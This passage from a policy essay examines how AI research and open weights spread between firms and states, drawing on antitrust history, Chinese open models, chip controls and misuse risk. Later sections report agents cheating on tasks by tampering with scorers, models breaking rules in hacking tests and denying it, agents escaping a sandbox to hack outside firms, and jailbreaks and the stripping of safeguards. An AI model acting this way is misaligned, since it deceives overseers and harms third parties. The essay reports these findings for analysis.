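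The researchers compared this explanation with others, including changes in taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a company. Slower spread of knowledge from leaders to followers accounted for more of the changes than any other explanation they considered. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred how fast knowledge spread largely from how well the model reproduced other trends. But they also found that the largest companies were collecting a growing share of patents, which would make it harder for others to use the patented ideas.

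The study gives a reason to expect more concentration if leading AI developers succeed in keeping their methods secret. Developers have become more secretive since ChatGPT, but followers have caught up with each major advance faster than with the one before. Distillation, open weights and employees who change jobs seem to have made up for the papers that developers no longer publish. The study is also relevant to Ball's objection. Ball mentions that a developer earns less from work it expects others to copy, but not that close competition gives it a stronger reason to keep improving.

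*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) examines a case of forced sharing. In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm, so other manufacturers had few customers. The case ended in 1956 with a court order, known as a consent decree, that left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents to American companies for free. These included many patents from Bell Labs, its research arm, that were unrelated to telephones.

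The researchers counted how often later patents cited Bell's and compared this with citations of similar patents that the decree did not affect. Other companies built more on Bell's inventions after 1956, and the increase lasted. Young and small companies contributed much of it, but all of it came from outside telecommunications. Telephone equipment makers could now use Bell's patents, but they still could not sell to Bell's telephone companies, and the researchers found no effect on innovation in that industry.

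Shared AI research will probably do the most good where the people who use it can reach customers without going through the leading company. A startup can use an open model to build software for dentists because no AI developer controls dentists' offices. It will have a harder time if the leader owns the cloud service it must rent, the phone platform its app runs on or the office software its customers already use. Similarly, published methods help a new model developer only if it can get chips and find buyers.

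There are also important differences between the two cases:

- The decree kept Bell out of most other businesses. Companies in those industries could use Bell's inventions without worrying that Bell would become a competitor. No such rule stops an AI developer from entering its customers' industries.
- The government chose what Bell had to share. AI developers decide for themselves what to publish, and leaders can keep back whatever gives them the greatest advantage.
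- A patent license gives permission to build something, while an open-weight model is already built. Small companies can therefore use it faster than they could use a patent.

Free access to Bell's patents made other industries more inventive, but Bell kept its telephone monopoly for almost three more decades, until another government antitrust case broke it up in 1984.

### Universities and a research commons

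Universities have supplied many of the ideas behind modern AI, and their researchers can study a company's products without working for it. But most universities cannot afford to train a leading model. NTIA reported that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, puts the full cost of a new version of a leading model in the billions of dollars.

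Companies have also overtaken public institutions as owners of large computers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Companies also produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

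Suppose a university has a thousandth of a company's computing power, both use the same methods, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year for both. By the formula from the previous section, the university would lag the company in training by ln(1000)/ln(12) years, or about 2.8 years. Publishing more research would not shorten this lag, since the two already share every method.

Studying a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. For an important experiment, a university with several hundred chips could spare the 64 or so needed to run Kimi K3. Open weights therefore let universities examine models only months behind the best, even though they could not have trained them.

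New ideas from universities still reach the largest models quickly. Lambert gives the example of Gated Delta Networks, a design introduced in late 2024. Universities did much of the work on it, and by mid-2026 leading open models were using closely related designs. This is a success for science, but it helps any developer that can afford to build a large model, including the leaders.

#### Konwinski's proposal

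Konwinski wants universities, companies and public bodies to build a research commons, a shared institution where scientists could work on the most advanced AI without joining a leading company. It would need a great deal of computing power, access to the best models, skilled staff, and money from governments and philanthropists. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not call for openness regardless of the risks. But he argues that secrecy is a poor route to safety, because mistakes in science come to light when many independent people can look for them.

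He compares this with the early internet, which grew out of research networks with open technical standards. Established telephone and computer companies had reasons to want a closed system, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed one that anyone could build on. The comparison is weak in one respect, because others could use the internet's standards at almost no cost once they were written, whereas a commons would have to pay for another large training run with each new generation of AI models.

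Konwinski accepts that the commons would never match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes having less money would push researchers toward different designs, safety methods, and tests that leading companies might overlook. This is plausible, since Moonshot and DeepSeek developed some of their most useful methods while short of chips. But some methods look useless in small experiments, and a commons with too few chips would miss them.

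#### Public projects so far

Several public projects already do part of this work. In January 2023, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. NTIA compared this with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on chips in about a year. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in 2024. In August 2025, the foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by Ai2 to build open models for scientists.

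European governments have bought large supercomputers. Switzerland used one to train its national model. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in about three weeks if nobody else used it. But many research groups share it, and the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model.

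A national supercomputer can support models that were impressive one or two years ago, and a great deal of research on newer ones. Competing with the leading companies' next models would take much more money, but a commons may not have to compete to serve as a check on those companies. Courts, legislators and journalists need experts who understand the technology and don't depend on a leading company for their salary or for permission to use its models. A commons that trained and employed such experts would be useful even if its own models stayed two years behind.

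### Restraining prices and restraining political power

Competition limits what a company can charge, which also limits its political power to some extent. A company that earns less has less to spend on lobbying, acquisitions, robots and factories. In Forethought's scenario, a company raises trillions of dollars before secretly building an army. Investors would be less likely to supply that much to a company whose customers could get nearly the same product elsewhere.

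Customers have influence only over the products a company chooses to sell them. A leading company could keep its best model for its own research and political planning, and sell an older one at a competitive price. Its customers might be well served and see nothing wrong. Low prices also wouldn't reveal whether a model sold to an army is secretly loyal to somebody at the company.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that governments can restrain a leading company in a way that competitors can't. Customers kept choosing Anthropic's models through months of growing competition, but a government directive took Fable 5, the company's newest model, off the market three days after its release. Governments can use such powers well or badly.

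Competitors can make it easier for a government to use its powers against a leading company. A ministry that relies on one company's model for everyday work will hesitate to punish that company, because doing so would also shut down the ministry's own systems. If the ministry has tested another model and can switch to it within days, the company can't use that dependence as a threat. The other model doesn't have to be the best in the world, but someone has to have prepared the switch in advance.

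Companies that compete for customers may still want the same things from politicians. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI compete in AI, and all of them signed the July letter. Their competition may keep prices down without giving any of them a reason to oppose the others on a law that would benefit them all.

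## Spreading AI between states, and power within them

The directive that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 also showed foreign governments how dependent they were on American AI. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an export control that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. The US Commerce Department imposed the controls because of the models' hacking capabilities and later removed them, according to *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD. But any government whose offices had relied on these models now knew that Washington could take them away at a few days' notice.

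A dominant state can use that dependence as a threat, but the threat is weaker against a country that runs a comparable model on its own machines. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that, after the episode, the policy analyst Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to the best American ones, "at least on the margin". Diffusion therefore restrains a dominant state by reducing its hold over foreign users, though it doesn't reduce the state's lead in chips or its military strength.

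### What an open model gives a smaller country

Hrant Kostanyan compares using closed models to renting and using open weights to owning in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open models and gains if governments agree with him. The comparison is still useful because an owner can keep citizens' data inside the country, adapt the model to a neglected language and go on using it during a dispute with the country it came from.

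Many governments have tried this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. By January 2026 it listed 139 projects, 50 of which were building language models (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). Of the 40 that disclosed their approach, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 uses of a known base model, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. American companies' models made up nearly two-thirds of these uses, so countries that want independence from American AI services often start from American weights.

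The United Arab Emirates built a flagship model on a Chinese one. In September 2025 the university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The country did not have to pay to train the base model, and Alibaba cannot switch K2-Think off, but the country did not gain the means to produce the next version of Qwen.

Switzerland took the more expensive route and trained its model, Apertus, from scratch. DeepSeek V3 gives a rough idea of what such a run can cost. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most governments could afford that, but keeping the same position relative to the leaders is much harder. If the cost rises 3.6-fold a year, as the Meek Models argument assumes for the leader, the equivalent run would cost about $260 million after three years, not counting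 salaries, data and failed experiments.

A country that adapts other developers' models avoids this bill as long as somebody keeps releasing them. If the releases stopped, its model would keep working but fall further behind the best closed models. The best closed model can already handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one, by the earlier estimate from Mozilla's figures. After a year without a new open model, that ratio would be about 8. Chavez warned of this danger after Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Meta has since returned to open weights, but the governments that build on Llama had no control over either decision.

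An open model also needs chips, data centers and people to maintain it, and a foreign supplier may provide all of these. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it exchanges one dependency for another. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how Ethiopia's government built its telephone network by awarding enormous contracts without competitive bidding and taking on more than a decade of repayments. The government had to split a later contract between two Chinese suppliers to recover some bargaining power.

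That comparison fits the cloud contracts and data centers sold alongside a model better than it fits the weights. Ethiopia could not copy its telephone network onto another company's equipment, but a government can move a downloaded model to any machine large enough to run it. The government's independence therefore depends on keeping the model separate from the hardware contract.

### Why China releases its models

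Chinese open models give other countries an alternative to American suppliers, and they also serve China's interests. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders think puts the country about two years behind the United States. Open releases also give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for, and Washington has no legal tools for regulating weights that anyone can already download.

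Openness also attracts users. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which cheap, open models win users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Chavez found that only one national project had used Qwen as its base before 2025, and that one more did so in each quarter of that year. Three of the four added in 2025 were in Thailand and the Emirates, both American partners.

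The United States had relied on having the best models, and Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks this strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A country can gain influence by supplying the models others build on, even if they are somewhat worse. Chinese releases therefore both limit American power and extend China's.

#### The shortage of chips

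Satellite photographs show how large the hardware gap is. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the interval is about 12%. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined closely were likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

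The gap will probably last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If each country's largest site set the size of its largest training run, the earlier formula would put China about 13 months behind, even with shared methods. Most measured lags are much shorter. Distillation and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad can each explain part of the difference.

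Both became harder to use in November 2026. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips, which CNAS (2026) examined in *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in November that the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were also doing more to block distillation. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that these measures are delaying flagship models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5.

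Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. If each new Moonshot model is three months behind the best closed model at release, people who use Moonshot's newest model are six months behind on average with a six-month interval. With a twelve-month interval, they are nine months behind on average and fifteen just before the next release. Another open developer's release could fill part of the gap, unless the same rule delays that developer too.

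Chinese developers may adapt. After visiting a major AI conference in Shanghai in July, analysts wrote in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the shortage of computing power had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Managing it required, among other things, that engineers spend time making models work on Chinese chips. But the analysts made that judgment four months before the new rule.

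#### Beijing's own controls

The Chinese government also has doubts about unlimited release. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included even barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). On October 16 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when users access them through a developer's online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

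A country worried about being cut off is safer relying on model weights, which nobody can take back, than on Chinese services, which Beijing or the company could later withdraw. The draft would restrict the weights and leave foreigners free to use the services.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models, but events so far are less clear. Days after the proposal, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that people have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, and the open releases have continued. Cheung and Wang expect a middle course, in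 which basic models remain free, advanced ones go through a security review and the most sensitive stay in China.

Neither Washington nor Beijing can recall models that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Washington uses one by restricting chips, and Beijing would use another if it required approval for new releases. Because these two states have the most influence over the next generation of models and can both slow its spread, diffusion restrains a dominant state less reliably than the number of free models suggests.

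### Rulers and their citizens

If the spread of AI research brings rival governments closer together in power, each will be less able to dominate the other. But each may also gain more control over its own people, so power could become more concentrated within states even as it is divided more evenly between them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he says that whether such models have open weights is irrelevant to this danger. His company sells closed models and would benefit from limits on its Chinese competitors, though he denies ever having wanted a ban on open models. He is right that a government can repress people with a model it never releases. But the danger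 also depends on what research and weights that government can get from abroad, since these can help it acquire such a model.

A weaker model may be enough for surveillance, because sorting private messages by topic or attitude does not take the world's best model. A lag of several months therefore gives citizens little protection. Reading messages once required a large staff, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. At the average of 68 cents per million tokens that American businesses were paying in September 2026, a model could read ten million messages of 100 tokens each for $680. A company that sells only online access can refuse the secret police as a customer, but no one can withhold a model they have already downloaded.

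Citizens can download the same model. A journalist, for example, can use it to search leaked documents without sending them to a company that the government can pressure. But the government already controls the message archives, the cameras and the police, so it gains more from the same software than citizens do.

A model can also spread censorship. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models, and that foreign users can spread it by adopting these models. Open weights partly remedy this, since users can examine and retrain the model. But most people who use an application built on it will never do so, and may not know which model the application uses.

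Armies are also interested in open models. NTIA's 2024 report *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival states could use them in military and intelligence planning. A CNAS commentary from August 2026 treats the Chinese military's adoption of Chinese open models as a present threat. Yet China's army could probably get models from Chinese companies even if they didn't publish the weights, so public release may add little to its strength. Public release helps an army or police force more in a country without an advanced developer, because its government could otherwise use only what a foreign company agreed to sell it.

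How a free model affects citizens therefore depends a great deal on who receives it and what already limits their power. If a government has suppressed the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that could also have used the model, it mostly helps the government.

### Existing powers or newcomers

As Bostrom argued, openness favors those who already have wealth and power if hardware is scarce. That gives a reason to support openness to anyone who would rather have advanced AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present power, than by whichever laboratory gets lucky. People who think power is badly distributed now have a reason to oppose it.

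If chips are plentiful and one idea is missing, openness helps small groups. Suppose a large group makes discoveries ten times as fast as a small one. If all earlier work is public and one discovery remains, the small group has a 1 in 11 chance of making it first. If both groups instead keep their work secret, and each must make the last five discoveries itself, the small group's chance of finishing first falls to about 1 in 1,750. Secrecy favors the large group because the small one would have to be lucky repeatedly.

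Conditions in 2026 look more like those in which hardware is scarce. Computing power explained most of the performance of the best models that Mertens and colleagues studied, and Moonshot is already changing its plans because it fears losing access to chips. But computing power is less widely distributed between countries than Bostrom assumed. The United States has acquired nearly three-quarters of the computing power added recently, although it produces only about a quarter of the world's economic output. If everyone shared their methods today, influence would depend on who owns the chips. That would favor American companies and the government that regulates them far more than it would favor existing powers in general.

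Ideas could still become decisive. OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining suggests that valuable methods remain to be found, and Epoch AI found that much computing power is outside the top developers' control. Someone with a powerful new method might be able to rent enough of it. Even then, small groups would have worse odds than in Bostrom's example, because AI now does part of the research. A laboratory with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers, which also improves its chance of finding the missing idea.

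### One government-led project

If power will go to governments and whoever controls the hardware anyway, a democratic government could combine the leading developers into one supervised project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.

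The first argument for a single project is that it could take more time over safety. Competing companies have a reason to skip safety work that would let a rival pass them. A merged project would have no Western rival, and by pooling everyone's chips it might get further ahead of China. With a twelve-month lead, it could stop for six months of testing and still be ahead, which would be impossible with a three-month lead. It could also spend more on security and would have fewer separate systems to defend, which would make its weights harder for criminals or other states to steal.

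Openness could also make coordination harder. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the highest level, which could be a dictatorship or a body that many people control. Openness makes both less likely. A world without a singleton may be unable to stop someone from using a technology that makes attack much easier than defense. Agreement should also be easier to reach if only a few parties have advanced AI.

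Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain in time would be large. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American work. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Competition can also improve safety, since companies examine one another's products and want to look more responsible than their rivals. And a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. The June 2026 directive showed how quickly it could do so.

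Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any one of several competitors, and no other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would lose the commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power. All of this would make a coup easier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme version, in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes the world's government in practice.

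Careful design could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and forbid the project itself to lobby or buy media companies. A narrower plan would centralize only pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model, and leave the later stages to private firms. Hadshar and Davidson reply that competitors must sell good products to survive, whereas a powerful project could abandon rules that are only policy. They conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but stress how uncertain they are.

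Events since 2024 have strengthened the concern about access. Competition has given customers cheaper models and several suppliers. A single project would have had little reason to provide either. If the American developers merged and stopped publishing, most of the world would depend for an alternative on open models from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Those companies now face limits on renting chips abroad and may soon need the Chinese government's approval to release their best work.

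## What less cautious developers and users gain

An open model that makes a government less dependent on American companies is also available to anyone who wants to misuse it. Published methods reach developers who may build the next model less carefully than the company that invented the methods would. A criminal who downloads a model is limited to what that model makes possible, but a careless developer can create a more capable system that nobody can control.

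### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that sells access to a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that check what customers send and receive, and closes the accounts of people who misuse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of these protections are lost when the weights are released. People who run the model on their own machines can switch off the checking programs, and the developer never sees their requests. The refusals remain because they are part of the model, but further training can remove them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make this difficult and expensive.

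The developer also can't take back a mistake in an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released four months later, which has had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

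A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much can depend on the checking programs. The biosecurity organization SecureBio received access three weeks before the model's release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the checking programs were off. With all safeguards on, the model refused every time. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused even without the checking programs. A downloaded model is much like one tested with those programs off. If OpenAI had released the early version's weights, it could not have corrected the copies.

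Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments that greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons. In one, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss did not work. Filtering may be even less useful against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

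Open models have already caused clear harm in one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Making this material did not require the most advanced models, so restricting only those would not have prevented it.

### Biological weapons and marginal risk

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports the results of one test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting needed for dangerous laboratory work. gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best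 models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add some biological capability, but judged the addition small and went ahead. This is an argument from marginal risk. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, an attacker could have used R1 or Kimi K2 and been almost as capable.

Users of a model that scores high on such a test still need materials, equipment and time to make a weapon. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews how far these tests are from estimating real-world risk. Zhang suggests that developers should first specify the attacker they have in mind, including the person's skills, prior knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time. A state weapons program with its own experts may learn little from a model that answers like an expert, while a beginner may learn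 a great deal but still have no laboratory. People who have some training and equipment but lack one part of the necessary knowledge may gain the most.

Testing may not show whether a model would help an attacker, even when the developer knows what kind of attacker to test for. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, despite extensive tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A developer that is unsure can release a closed model, watch how people use it and tighten the rules later, but it cannot revise its decision after releasing an open one.

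Marginal risk also depends on what a release is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI, and each of ten successive open models adds two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only two points to what is already available, but together the ten raise the attacker's chance to 25%. A single developer that can't influence the others is right to compare its model with existing ones, but a government that could restrict all ten releases should look at the total.

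### Closed models with weak safeguards

Some closed models are also easy to misuse. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading American models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards, as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to get harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

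These weaknesses in closed models reduce the marginal risk of an open model. If an attacker can get help from Grok for $58, an open model with the same abilities currently adds little risk. But xAI can fix Grok, and FAR.AI found that defenses already existed for every kind of attack that worked. Nobody can fix every copy of an open model, so its marginal risk may rise as closed models become safer.

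Even the better-protected models sometimes fail. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, reported that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time with Astra and 72% of the time with Neon. In practice, the company may notice the first few attempts and close the account, but someone with an open model can keep trying unobserved.

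### Whether followers are less careful than leaders

The spread of research to followers would matter less if they were as cautious as the leaders. Published safety policies are one sign of caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. In a typical policy, Zhang explains, the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Nearly all of the policies cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

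These promises are weak evidence, because nobody knows whether companies would keep them under pressure. They also leave an open developer with fewer choices than a closed one. When a closed model crosses a threshold, its developer can offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked. An open developer can limit who uses its model only by withholding the weights, at least for a time.

Tests of how models behave allow a more direct comparison. Gray Swan gave AI agents ordinary tasks and measured how often they cheated, for example by tampering with the program that scored their work. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan tested 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. The table combines its figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,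 2026).

| Model | Weights | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
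| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated much less often than the open developers' models. 何 (2026), in *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, lists Nvidia, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) among the companies whose models cheated in at least a tenth of runs. But Google is also a leading developer, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any of the open models, as did xAI's Grok. The best open model's cheating rate was also close to that of Claude Opus 5. Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the small difference between Opus 5 and the best open model could be due to chance.

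The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the documents and websites an agent reads, but attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, from the security company F5, ranks GLM-5.2, a model from the follower Zhipu AI, fourth of 31 in ability but 24th in security. F5 has an interest in drawing attention to such weaknesses.

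On average, diffusion seems to strengthen developers whose models behave worse. But these tests measure a developer's caution only indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money to spend on safety than most followers, and a follower with the same money might spend it the same way. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognize when they are in a test, so a low rate of cheating may partly reflect models behaving better when they know they are being watched.

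Government tests have found problems in leading developers' models too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to break the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, the models often denied having done so.

That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a security test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

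A leader's caution can matter more than a follower's because the leader has the most capable model and so encounters each new danger first, before anyone else has had time to prepare. By the time a follower builds a similar model, companies may have repaired the flaws that the leader's model exposed. A careless follower is more dangerous when the harm is hard to prepare for, or when the follower is so close behind that it encounters the new danger almost as soon as the leader does.

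### The option to pause

Diffusion can also make a careful leader less cautious. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes two precautions that become harder to take when a competitor is close behind. One is pausing to test a system or finish work on controlling it, and the other is using a safety method that makes the AI slower or less capable. A competitor that took neither precaution might pass the leader.

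How long a leader can pause before its followers catch up depends on how they make progress. If the best open model is four months behind and its developer keeps up its usual speed while the leader stops, the developer will reach the leader's level in four months. But followers also learn by copying the leaders' models. If the developer could manage only half its usual speed without new models to copy, it would need eight months. A pause in releases could therefore give a leader more time than the measured lag.

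The main obstacle to a pause by one company is competition from other leading companies, rather than open models. If Anthropic paused alone, it would fall behind its closest competitor, OpenAI, even if every open developer stopped releasing models, because OpenAI develops its best models without relying on open weights. Open developers would become the main obstacle if the leading companies agreed to pause together.

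Developers sometimes pause despite competition. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says the July accident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But stopping after an accident is easier to justify to investors than stopping because of a danger that has not yet caused harm.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories warn that AI research could soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed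 to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter's aim as building tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not call for a slowdown now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and their companies endorsed it. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

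The letter is useful evidence for Bostrom's argument because the people under pressure say that the pressure affects them. But they also have a motive to say so, since it makes their own company's speed look like everyone's problem. Among the letter's critics, Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought it understated the risk of extinction, while others saw any preparation for an international agreement as a step toward tyranny.

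OpenAI had signed the open letter in favor of open weights four days earlier. A company can consistently support both letters as long as nobody is slowing down. But a slowdown would have to include every developer that could carry on without the others, and diffusion increases their number. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first. That is plausible while so few places have enough chips to train the best models. If methods became so efficient that many more companies could train such models, the agreement would need more members.

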